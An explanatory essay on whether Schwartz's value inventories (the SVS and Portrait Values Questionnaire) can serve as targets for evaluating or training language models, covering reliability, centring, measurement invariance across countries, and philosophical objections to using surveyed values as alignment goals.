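# Value Surveys as Targets for AI Alignment: What the Schwartz Inventories Can and Cannot Measure

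## What a value survey measures and how it could be used in alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build them, use them or live alongside them would want. Developers often state the goal as a system "aligned with human values". They need something to measure if they want to train a model toward that goal or check whether a new model is closer to it than the last one.

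For decades, psychologists have measured what people value, mostly by asking them. A value inventory is a standard questionnaire on which respondents report how important various aims are to them. Scoring the answers produces a value profile of a person, a group or an AI model, with one score for each value. The inventories that researchers use most in work on AI follow a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

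The AI systems discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Developers then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples that show the answers they want. Because the items and answers of a value inventory are both text, researchers have been able to give the questionnaire to models and to turn people's answers into fine-tuning examples. How much either use can achieve depends on what the questionnaire measures.

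### Values in Schwartz's sense

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a value can be almost anything a person approves of. Schwartz wrote the proposal for the European Social Survey, which has questioned people across Europe every two years since 2002 and adopted a version of his method.

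Values, unlike attitudes, must apply across situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, whereas an opinion about a tax concerns only that tax. Survey researchers had often confused the two, and Schwartz gives an example. A popular four-item scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they chose for their country. Clarke and colleagues showed in 1999 that replacing the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating jobs changed the number of people in each class. The scale was partly measuring economic conditions, since the jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high and the prices item did so when inflation was high.

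In this theory, a value's importance is always relative to that of other values. Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but may also mean giving up some pleasure, independence and excitement. Schwartz therefore expects people's actions to be guided more by how they rank their values than by the strength of any single value.

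Schwartz derives ten broad values from needs he takes to be universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need for smooth interaction and group survival, since both require people to hold back impulses that would hurt others.

| Value | The goal behind it | Some items that represent it |
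|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | ambitious, capable |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | freedom, creativity |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | equality, social justice |
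| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows and meets often | helpful, honest, loyal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social rules | obedient, politeness |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | social order, family security |

Some of these names are misleading. Benevolence covers only the people close to the respondent, and concern for strangers belongs to universalism. Honesty, which many people would want most from an AI system, is one of several items under benevolence and has no score of its own.

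### The circle

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values are compatible, in that one action can often serve both. Personal success, for example, tends to bring status. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others, and a taste for novelty is hard to reconcile with preserving old customs.

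Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the other runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement.

The circle describes how ratings vary from person to person. Researchers correlate the ratings across many respondents and apply multidimensional scaling, which maps items close together if the same people tend to rate them highly. Schwartz reports the same basic arrangement in samples from 67 countries.

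The theory also predicts how values relate to traits outside the questionnaire. If a trait correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall step by step in both directions round the circle. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports correlations that can be used to check this. They come from European Social Survey answers by 54,673 people in 29 countries, including how religious each person felt. Tradition had the highest correlation with religiosity, at 0.30. In one direction, the correlations fall through conformity (0.12), security (0.11), and power and achievement (both −0.04) to hedonism (−0.18). In the other, they fall through benevolence (0.02), universalism (0.01), self-direction (−0.13) and stimulation (−0.14) to hedonism again. The order matches the prediction, although most of the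 correlations are weak.

The division into ten values is only a convenience. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that values blend into one another around the circle, so researchers can divide it as finely as their purpose requires. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch, Vecchione and colleagues, 2012) divided it into nineteen and found support for the finer list in 15 samples from ten countries. The nineteen include separate scores for freedom of thought and freedom of action, and for tolerance, justice and care for nature. Humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, are also separate values in this version.

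### Two ways of asking

The original inventory, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 57 values by name, each with a short explanation. Social justice, for example, is explained as righting injustice and looking after the weak. Respondents first pick the values that matter most and least to them. They then rate every value as a guiding principle in their life, from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), with −1 for any they oppose. Schwartz found that only 46 of the items have nearly the same meaning across countries, so only those count towards the ten scores.

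Schwartz and his colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for people with little schooling, who struggle with a task this abstract. It describes people without using the word "value". One portrait is of somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and another is of somebody who prizes new ideas and likes doing things in an original way. Respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six labels, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researcher infers respondents' values from the portraits they identify with. Schwartz reports that the team simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

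The direction of the comparison is also deliberate. Respondents compare the portrait with themselves, which keeps their attention on the few traits it describes. If they started from themselves, they would think of many things about themselves that the portrait leaves out, and might miss a real similarity.

Four of the six labels on the answer scale express some degree of likeness and only two deny it, because Schwartz found in pretests that people use the favourable side more. An average of 3.5, the midpoint of the numbers from 1 to 6, therefore falls between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me" and indicates mild likeness rather than indifference.

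| Inventory | Items | What the respondent reads | Values it can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | A named value with a gloss | 10 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | A short portrait, usually two sentences | 10 |
| PVQ-21 (European Social Survey, rounds 1–11) | 21 | A portrait of two sentences | 10 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | A portrait of one sentence | 10 or 19 |
| Revised European Social Survey scale (from round 12) | 20 | A gender-neutral statement about "this person" | 10 or 19 |

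These versions are not interchangeable. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the newest one in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* and warn that its scores are not directly comparable with those of the old 21-item scale, because both the content and the format of the items have changed. The SVS has an item for honesty, but no portrait in the 21-item scale mentions telling the truth. That scale's two benevolence portraits are about helping the people nearby and being loyal to friends.

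The SVS assumes that people are conscious of their abstract values and can report them, while the PVQ assumes only that they can recognise whether a description of someone else fits them. Both assume that the respondent has a self to consult, which a developer cannot take for granted in a language model.

### Scores and centring

To score the PVQ, a researcher numbers the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") and averages the items that belong to each value. The difficulty is that people use the scale differently. Some find nearly every portrait a good likeness, and others are sparing with praise for all of them. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item scale, recommends a correction for anyone who compares priorities between people or groups. The researcher subtracts the respondent's own average over all items from the score for each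 value:

centred score = score for the value − respondent's mean over all items

Hypothetical respondent A rates benevolence 5.0 and averages 4.8 over the whole questionnaire, while B rates it 4.0 and averages 3.2. A third, C, answers every item exactly two points lower than A.

| Respondent | Benevolence | Mean over all items | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
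| C | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

A's raw score for benevolence is higher than B's, but centring reverses the order because B rates benevolence well above their other values, while A rates it only slightly above the rest. If behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, as Schwartz holds, B is more likely to give something up for a friend. GESIS advises against centring for some other purposes, such as studying how the values relate to one another, where the statistical methods already account for differences in how people use the scale.

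Centring discards the overall level of the answers. A and C come out identical, although A says the benevolent portrait is "like me" and C says it is only "a little like me". A respondent who answers "very much like me" to every portrait gets the same profile of zeros as one who answers "not like me at all" to every portrait. The deviations over all items must also add up to zero, so one value's score can rise only if another's falls, and centred profiles cannot show that a person has come to care more about everything.

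Most value researchers have treated a respondent's mean rating, which is lost in centring, as a habit of answering and have been glad to remove it. Borg and Bardi argue that it may partly reflect how far a person is guided by values at all. In the European data, the mean rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Self-direction correlated at 0.23 with a sense of direction before centring and at 0.11 after it. These correlations are small, and some could arise because people who tend to agree with whatever they read will endorse the portraits and also agree that they feel positive about themselves. That explanation fits less well with the 0.14 correlation between the mean rating and general health, which respondents rated from very bad to very good rather than by agreeing with a statement. Borg and Bardi leave open whether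 researchers should centre. For work on AI, it is probably safest to report both centred and uncentred scores, since a comparison between a model and a human group can give different results on each.

### What makes a score trustworthy

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers test it by giving the same people the questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, or by checking whether people give similar answers to items meant to measure the same value. The second test is hard for a short inventory to pass because Schwartz chooses items that cover different aspects of a value. For example, wealth and authority both count towards power, but a person may want one without the other.

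Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users think it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a respondent who gives the same flattering answers every month has reliable scores that reveal little about what guides their choices. One sign of validity is agreement between different methods, such as the SVS and the PVQ. Another is a link between the values a person or model reports when asked directly (stated values) and the values shown in their choices and actions (enacted values). In one comparison, Schwartz found that Israeli students who had chosen economics or business averaged 3.54 on power, compared with 2.66 for those in the humanities.

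Measurement invariance concerns comparisons between groups. It is the condition that a questionnaire works the same way in each of them. A common statistical model treats the answer to an item as

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the value, and the intercept is the expected answer when the value's score is zero. If the loadings are equal in two groups, researchers can compare how values relate to other things in each group. To compare the groups' averages, they need equal intercepts as well. Otherwise, two groups could care equally about security and still score differently because wording or custom raises one group's answers.

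Interviews can reveal how such a failure might arise. When researchers tried out the revised European scale on 21 people living in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as they were before the war or as they had since become. Another comment was that an item about a strong state did not specify which state. Sommer and colleagues report that the team added the word "now" to the instructions and a note for translators about the state. They leave formal tests of invariance until the survey data arrive. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) ran such tests on the PVQ-RR in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, using answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Even good results across human groups cannot establish that an inventory works the same way in a language model.

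### Describing, evaluating and training

A value inventory can be used to describe what people value, to evaluate the values a model expresses, or to train a model towards a particular value profile. Discussions of values and AI often fail to distinguish these uses, but an inventory can be good enough for one and useless for another.

Schwartz built the inventories for description, which requires reliable and valid scores, invariance wherever groups are compared, and a sample that represents the population. Individual answers can be less reliable when describing a country than when describing a person, because random errors largely cancel out in a large average. A developer might use such a description to learn how much priorities differ between two countries that will use the same product. It would not settle whether the product should share those priorities, because that depends on what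 an AI system is for.

When the profile serves as an evaluation target, the developer gives the survey to a model and uses its score to judge whether it is aligned. The model's answers have to stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new order of the answer options. The items have to measure the same things in the model as in people, and the answers have to be related to what the model does when nobody is asking about values. The developer must also decide whose profile to use as the standard and how to measure closeness to it. If a model answers like respondent C and the human standard is respondent A, the match is perfect on centred scores, but on raw scores the model is two points off on every value. Even a perfect match on the 21-item scale would not show whether the model tells its users the truth.

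The most demanding use of a value survey is as a training target, where the developer trains the model to produce a particular profile or the set of answers behind it. If the model has not been trained on the questionnaire, a high benevolence score might indicate a wider tendency to help. Once training rewards the answers themselves, the model may learn to give them without changing in any other way. The developer hopes for transfer, a change in behaviour outside the format of the training. A better PVQ score after training on PVQ answers shows only that the model has learned those answers. Evidence of transfer has to come from elsewhere, such as the choices the model makes in ordinary tasks that never mention values.

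## How precisely value surveys measure people

Anyone who compares a language model with people needs to know how precisely the survey measures people. If a survey cannot show whether a person cares more about security or tradition, it cannot show that a model has ranked those two values wrongly for that person. Psychologists have tested the Schwartz inventories on people for more than thirty years, and the precision they have found depends heavily on whether the profile describes one person, a group or a country.

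### Finding the circle in the data

Schwartz (1992), in *Universals in the content and structure of values*, asked whether particular values mean the same thing to different groups and whether those values have a common structure. When he averaged the results of 36 samples from 20 countries, weighting each sample equally, all ten values had their own regions on the map of correlations. Tradition lay outside conformity, not beside it as an earlier version of the theory had predicted, so he revised the theory. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one culture along with the random noise, so this map could not show how well any single sample matched it.

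Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, analysed each sample separately, using SVS answers from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most were schoolteachers or university students. At least two judges examined each sample's map and tried to draw boundaries around the values. A region counted only if Schwartz had judged beforehand that at least 70% of its items could express that value. In 29% of samples, each of the ten values had its own region. In 84%, every value had either its own region or one that it shared with a predicted neighbour. Schwartz attributes about two-thirds of the straying between neighbouring regions to statistical error.

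He measured the fit to the circle by counting how many swaps of neighbouring values it took to restore the predicted order. The median was 1.7 swaps. A random order would rarely need fewer than seven, and all but one of the samples needed fewer than that. The fit was somewhat worse in the Far East and South America, though samples from the same part of the world could differ a great deal. The order for Brazilian students needed no swaps, while the order for Mexican teachers needed 6.5. The two broad axes were more consistent across samples than the ten values, with one appearing in 96 of the 97 samples and the other in 94.

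The same maps show whether individual items keep their meaning from place to place. "Honest" largely does, falling in the benevolence region in 94% of samples and in an adjacent region in the other 6%. "Self-respect" fell in its usual region, achievement, in only 36%.

Drawing boundaries on a map leaves room for judgement, especially when researchers know the theory, so Schwartz and Cieciuch used a calculation when they tested the PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups. Their map of all the groups combined showed the 19 values in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to line up with the combined one and compared the coordinates using Tucker's phi, which equals 1 when two sets of coordinates are proportional. They treated anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which separates personal from social concerns. On the second, which separates growth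 from self-protection, 40 matched, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. Groups in more developed countries tended to match better on this dimension (a correlation of 0.48 with the Human Development Index).

The SVS does much worse in such comparisons. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite Ronald Fischer's analysis of 53 samples of teachers, in which the average congruence for the ten values was 0.525, compared with 0.953 for the PVQ-RR. *Cultural validity trouble in measuring value concept* (2018) reports, based on a sample of 389 teachers, that the SVS lacked construct validity in Turkey. One sample of teachers can't settle the question for a whole country, but researchers who rely on the SVS should check its structure again in each new population, especially one as new as a language model.

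### Reliability, value by value

The circle concerns how values relate to one another across many people. A separate question is how consistently a few items measure any one of them. Psychologists usually answer it with Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items for a value and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha is higher when there are more items and when people answer them more alike.

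In the 49 groups, the 19 values had a mean alpha of 0.70, with three items each. Fifteen of them exceeded 0.60, the threshold that Schwartz and Cieciuch chose for such short scales, in at least 41 groups. The other four were less dependable:

| Value | Mean alpha | Groups above 0.60 (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in thought | 0.65 | 35 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 27 |
| Personal security | 0.58 | 16 |
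| Humility | 0.47 | 4 |

*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) also found low reliability for humility, with alphas ranging from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for care for nature. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that rewriting the items would not help, because humility borders on both self-restraint and concern for others, and three closely similar items may be unable to capture both. However, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, concluded that the inventory measures the 19 values consistently.

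Cronbach's alpha is an imperfect measure of a survey's precision. Schwartz deliberately chose varied items, which lowers alpha. But alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it misses any error that affects all of a respondent's answers that day, such as the effect of their mood.

More items would help, but they would make the survey longer. An alpha of 0.70 from three items implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between them. By the formula above, reaching 0.90 with items of the same quality would take 12 items per value, or 228 items for all 19 values.

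### One person's profile

Reliability can be turned into a margin of error. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, so the rest is error, and the standard error of one person's score is

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.7. The standard error of measurement is then √0.3, or about 0.55. Somebody who scores 4.5 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 3.4 to 5.6, which covers most of the favourable half of the answer scale.

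Ordering two values is harder, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.77. If a person's benevolence score is 0.4 above their security score, and neither order was more likely beforehand, the chance that they really put benevolence first is about 70%. The gap would have to be about 1.5 before a 95% interval excluded a tie. With three items per value, moving one answer by one label, from "like me" to "very much like me", changes a score by 0.33, which is most of the 0.4 gap.

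The table shows the results of the same calculation for the mean alphas that Schwartz and Cieciuch report for the main inventories. The last two columns are in standard deviations.

| Inventory | Scores | Mean alpha | Standard error for one person | Gap needed to order two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | 4 broad groups of values | 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| PVQ-RR | 10 values | 0.76 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
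| PVQ-RR | 19 values | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| PVQ-40 | 10 values | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| SVS | 10 values | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| PVQ-21 | 10 values | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.8 |

A more detailed profile is therefore less certain. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of instruments used in different cultures, also rates the PVQ versions above the SVS for internal consistency. But even in the best row of the table, two scores must differ by more than a standard deviation before the difference can be trusted. An inventory can show that a person values kindness far above power, but it cannot reliably rank all ten of that person's values. A developer who fitted an assistant to an individual user's ranking would be fitting it partly to noise.

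### Change over time and habits of answering

Some apparent measurement error could be real change in people's values. In a 2022 review, *Personal Values Across Cultures*, Lilach Sagiv and Schwartz conclude that the order of an adult's values is substantially stable over time. Upheavals can still shift it. Migrants' values tend to change after they move, and new mothers often come to value stability more and openness to change less, but new fathers typically do not. A profile of a settled adult population should therefore stay usable for some years, but a profile of people whose lives have just changed may not.

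Stable answers can still be biased, because people differ in how generously they rate everything. Centring removes this difference. The SVS also addresses it by having people pick their most and least important values first, so that everyone starts with the two ends of the scale in mind. Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings partly because people can hold two values equally important, and a ranking forces them to place one above the other.

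Respondents' wish to look good is harder to correct for. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that people tend to think it socially desirable to consider values important, which is why the PVQ has more response labels for similarity than for dissimilarity. The extra labels don't make the answers more candid. Centring doesn't help much either. If a respondent who wants to seem kind raises their benevolence score and leaves power alone, subtracting the average of all their answers leaves most of that distortion in place.

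Survey researchers cannot easily separate this bias from real values by testing how much respondents care about approval. People who truly value conformity do care about approval, so a correlation between conformity scores and approval scores could reflect either honest answers or answers meant to win approval.

The setting may also affect people's answers. In the first round of the European Social Survey, 66% of respondents answered the values scale aloud to an interviewer, and another 20% filled it in with the interviewer present. But almost everyone in Finland and Sweden, and half of the respondents in Norway, returned it by post. If an interviewer's presence makes people present themselves more favourably, part of any difference between Finland and Greece comes from how the survey was administered.

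### From scores to behaviour

The case for taking stated values seriously rests largely on their connection with what people do. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) summarises one kind of evidence for this connection, which comes from elections. In Israel in 1988, when parties were competing over religious practice and secular life, tradition and self-direction were the values that best separated their supporters. In Italy in 2001, security and power went with support for the centre-right, and universalism and benevolence with support for the centre-left. A study of 14 countries found that the important values changed with the subject of political competition. Where the competition was over national security and equal rights, the important values were security and conformity against universalism and self-direction. Where it was over the distribution of wealth,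 they were power and achievement against universalism and benevolence. So even when a value profile predicts choices, it doesn't do so by a fixed rule, because the prediction depends on what is at stake in the choice.

In *Values and Behavior*, Anat Bardi and Schwartz (2003) matched each of the ten values with a set of everyday behaviours that express it, then compared people's value scores with reports of how often they behaved in those ways. The reports came from the people themselves and from partners or peers, who are less likely to share the respondent's habits of answering. Researchers did not observe the behaviour directly. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only weakly related.

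Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms account for the difference. Most people help their friends whether or not they rate benevolence highly, because others expect it of them, but there is little social pressure to go skydiving. Benevolence may be the value a developer would most like to see in an assistant, but benevolence scores are among the least useful for predicting how people's behavior differs.

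Unreliable measurement also hides part of any real connection. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

The PVQ-21's average reliability is 0.57, so even with a perfect measure of behaviour, a true correlation of 0.40 between a value and a behaviour would appear as 0.30. This is a reason not to dismiss modest correlations. Correcting for unreliability raises the estimated correlation, but a researcher predicting behaviour from one person's actual score is still limited to the accuracy of the uncorrected figure.

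The correlation between tradition and religiosity in the European data is also 0.30. If both measures are normally distributed, a correlation of this size means that when two people differ in their scores, the one with the higher value score also ranks higher on the other measure about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.50, this happens 67% of the time. Correlations like these can help explain patterns across a population, but they are a poor guide to what one person will do on one occasion.

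### Groups and countries

Group averages are far more precise than individual scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their mean is 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of people in a random sample. For 1,000 people that is about 0.03, so a 95% interval extends about 0.06 in each direction. A gap of 0.4 between two values, which was too small to interpret in one person, is more than enough to rank them for a group of this size.

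How reliably a survey can rank two values depends on how far apart their scores are. In the 49 groups, the median centred score was 0.79 for caring for people close to oneself, 0.73 for being dependable towards them, 0.50 for concern for equality and justice, and −1.40 for power over people. In a group with these scores, a sample of 1,000 could reliably rank caring above concern for equality, but not above dependability, where the gap is only 0.07.

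Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found considerable agreement between nations about which values matter most and least. The PVQ-RR data show the same pattern, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and tradition and power at the bottom. Schwartz and Bardi recommend judging any one group against this common baseline, since a high benevolence score is unremarkable. Likewise, a model that puts benevolence first and power last resembles the average person in almost any country, which is not evidence that it resembles the people of a particular one.

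The small standard error also assumes a random sample. The European Social Survey draws one in each country, but most of the 49 PVQ-RR samples are convenience samples, made up of whoever the local researchers could recruit. The Costa Rican respondents were 19 years old on average and the British respondents were 45, so a difference in values between those two samples might reflect their generations rather than their countries.

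Even with ideal samples, comparing countries would require measurement invariance. Davidov and colleagues tested for it using answers to the PVQ-21 from 39,596 people in 20 countries. Some pairs of values correlated so strongly that the statistical model could not separate them. Before comparing countries, the researchers had to merge power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. The last merger is a problem for alignment because it combines concern for one's friends with concern for strangers and nature. In maps of the same data, all ten values could be given their own regions in 15 of the 20 countries, so people may well make these distinctions. Two items per value are probably too few for the stricter method to detect them.

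Davidov and colleagues then imposed three requirements, each adding to the one before, and Schwartz and Cieciuch later did the same with the PVQ-RR.

| Level of invariance | What must be equal across countries | PVQ-21, 20 countries | PVQ-RR, 49 groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Holds for seven values | Holds, after adjustments for power and achievement | Using the same list of values |
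| Metric | The loadings as well | Holds for seven values | Holds, or nearly so for power and achievement | Comparing how values relate to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Fails | Fails | Comparing average scores |

The fit was clearly too poor at the last step, which requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a customary minimum, the PVQ-21 scored 0.91 with equal loadings but 0.82 when the intercepts also had to be equal. For the self-transcendence values in the PVQ-RR, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that comparisons of country means on the PVQ-21 may not be meaningful.

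Unequal intercepts can shift a country's mean by much more than its standard error. Suppose a translation makes one of the three items for the security of society sound more appealing, so that people in that country rate it half a point higher than they otherwise would. The country's mean for the value would rise by 0.17, five times the standard error for 1,000 people. Adding respondents would not help, because the error is the same in every answer. The shift is also large compared with the real spread between groups, since the middle half of the 49 groups lies between 0.13 and 0.44 on this value.

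Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that metric invariance is enough for comparing the order of values across countries, even when the means cannot be compared. That seems safe for values whose means are far apart. It is harder to accept when the means are close, because an item that people in one country rate half a point too high also moves its value up that country's ranking.

Researchers can sometimes compare a few countries. Davidov and colleagues could compare Denmark and Spain on all seven values by letting the intercepts of five items differ and keeping the rest equal. Spaniards scored 0.91 higher on security and 0.42 higher on power and achievement, while Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism. The other differences were 0.12 or less. They could compare Belgium with Denmark on all seven values but with Spain on only five. Because they chose which intercepts to let differ after seeing where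 the model fitted badly, the smallest of these differences are not very reliable.

A developer who wants an assistant to reflect the difference between two countries therefore has to run this test for those countries and for the inventory and translations used. Without it, the survey can support the claim that people in both countries value benevolence much more than power, but not the claim that people in one country care slightly more about security than people in the other, however many people answered.

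## Whether a value profile can say what an AI should do

A developer needs an argument for building a value profile into an AI system, however precise the profile is. Some researchers have offered such an argument, but others object that a value profile is the wrong kind of target.

### The case for basic values

Schwartz's values have an advantage over many rival targets because they are defined. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The picks don't include reasons, and Ahmed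 and colleagues warn that they can reduce complex ideas rooted in particular cultures to binary choices.

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposes using Schwartz's ten values instead. The target is a list of ten numbers, one for each value. Each response also gets a score for each value: +1 if it serves the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it has no clear connection. The closer a response's scores are to the target, the higher the training reward.

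They compare this with the usual aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" model, which developers turn into lists of known risks such as hate speech and privacy violations. These lists cover a limited number of situations, may conflict with one another, and reflect the culture and period that produced them. Schwartz's ten dimensions are meant to describe any culture. A developer who moves to another country needs only new target numbers and can keep the model that scores the responses.

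The scores also show the reason for each judgement. When a user asks how much hitmen cost, one response warns that hiring one is illegal and offers help to anyone in danger. Yao and colleagues label it +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. Another response quotes prices, and they label it +1 on achievement but −1 on conformity and security. They argue that such labels can also identify risks that no one has listed. In their example, a user says their boss wants them to work at the weekend, and the model applauds this and offers efficiency tips. That response serves achievement at the expense of self-direction and security.

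These labels explain more than a preference between two responses does. But honesty, one of the three usual aims, has no separate score, so a target made of ten numbers cannot specify truthfulness separately from kindness.

Yao and colleagues suggest that experts such as sociologists could write the target, a national survey could supply it, or users could fill in an inventory themselves. The last two options assume that what people value is a good guide to what a model should do.

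### From what people value to what an assistant should do

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. An accurate survey of a slave-owning society's values would not have been a reason to build a machine that shared them.

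People who make mistakes of this kind may not notice them. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little hope may come to want less. He applies it to preferences, but value ratings may have the same weakness. Somebody who has never been free to choose how to live might rate self-direction low for that reason, and an assistant that matched the rating would help keep things as they are.

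Gabriel gives the best reply. In practice, developers can align AI only with beliefs about value, since they have no other access to value itself. Shared moral beliefs also help communities cooperate and settle conflicts, which is a reason to respect them even if no objective moral facts support them. A developer who ignored other people's beliefs and encoded the moral theory she thought correct would impose it on everyone who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair. A value survey is useful evidence of what they might accept, but someone still has to decide which of the recorded beliefs to act on.

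The reply does not address a more specific problem. The items in value inventories are about the respondent's own life, so a high hedonism score could mean that an assistant should help users enjoy themselves or that it should pursue whatever counts as pleasure for a machine. This ambiguity is dangerous in the case of power, because many people would like help gaining status, but few would want an assistant that sought control over people and resources for itself.

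Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) face the same difficulty in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, where they collect values through interviews. They acknowledge that the best values for a model may differ from a person's and that, for instance, an AI system's ideal role in therapy may differ from a human therapist's. Gabriel likewise expects people to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that helps run schools or hospitals.

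A researcher could avoid this problem by rewriting the items to ask how important it is that an assistant be obedient, loyal or adventurous. That seems worth doing, but the result would be a new instrument, and the decades of evidence on the Schwartz inventories would not carry over to it. Respondents might also have little idea yet of what they want from an assistant.

Yao and colleagues chose the target for their main experiment themselves instead of taking it from a survey. They set security, conformity, benevolence and universalism to 1 because those values are associated with safe responses, and achievement to 1 because it is related to basic capability. They set the other five values, including self-direction, to 0. They had decided how the model should behave and then described that behaviour in Schwartz's terms. This is a sensible way to use the theory, but the ten values only describe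 the target, and the developer still has to choose it.

### Averages and whose values count

If half of a population rates tradition 6 and self-direction 2, and the other half does the reverse, both values average 4. An assistant built to that profile would treat the two values as equally important, even though nobody in the population does.

Real disagreement is less extreme but still large. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) used 93,279 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey separate from Schwartz's, to test how well the world's most common answer to each question predicted individuals' answers. It was right 65% of the time when answers were sorted into broad positions and 49% of the time with finer distinctions, compared with 45% and 28% for random guessing. The most common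 answer among the people who most resembled the respondent on other questions did better, at 74% and 59%.

These questions cover opinions on migration, corruption and religion as well as values, so people probably disagree more on them than they do about values in Schwartz's sense. An average is a fair summary of the widespread view that benevolence matters more than power, but a poor one of the middle of the ranking, where people differ about security, tradition and self-direction.

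The average also depends on how the researcher weights people. Yao and colleagues report that in the European Social Survey, the French put security above self-direction and the Dutch do the opposite. Suppose the gap is 0.2 in France and 0.4 in the Netherlands. If the two countries count equally, self-direction leads by 0.1. If every person counts equally, security leads by about 0.07, because France has almost four times as many people. Collecting more data would not show which average is the right target for a product sold in both countries.

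Gabriel raises a deeper difficulty from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgements into a collective one. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate some very mild conditions. Averaging the ratings avoids Arrow's result because ratings contain more information than rankings, but it assumes that a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another. That assumption is doubtful when people use the scale differently and comparisons of country means fail tests of invariance.

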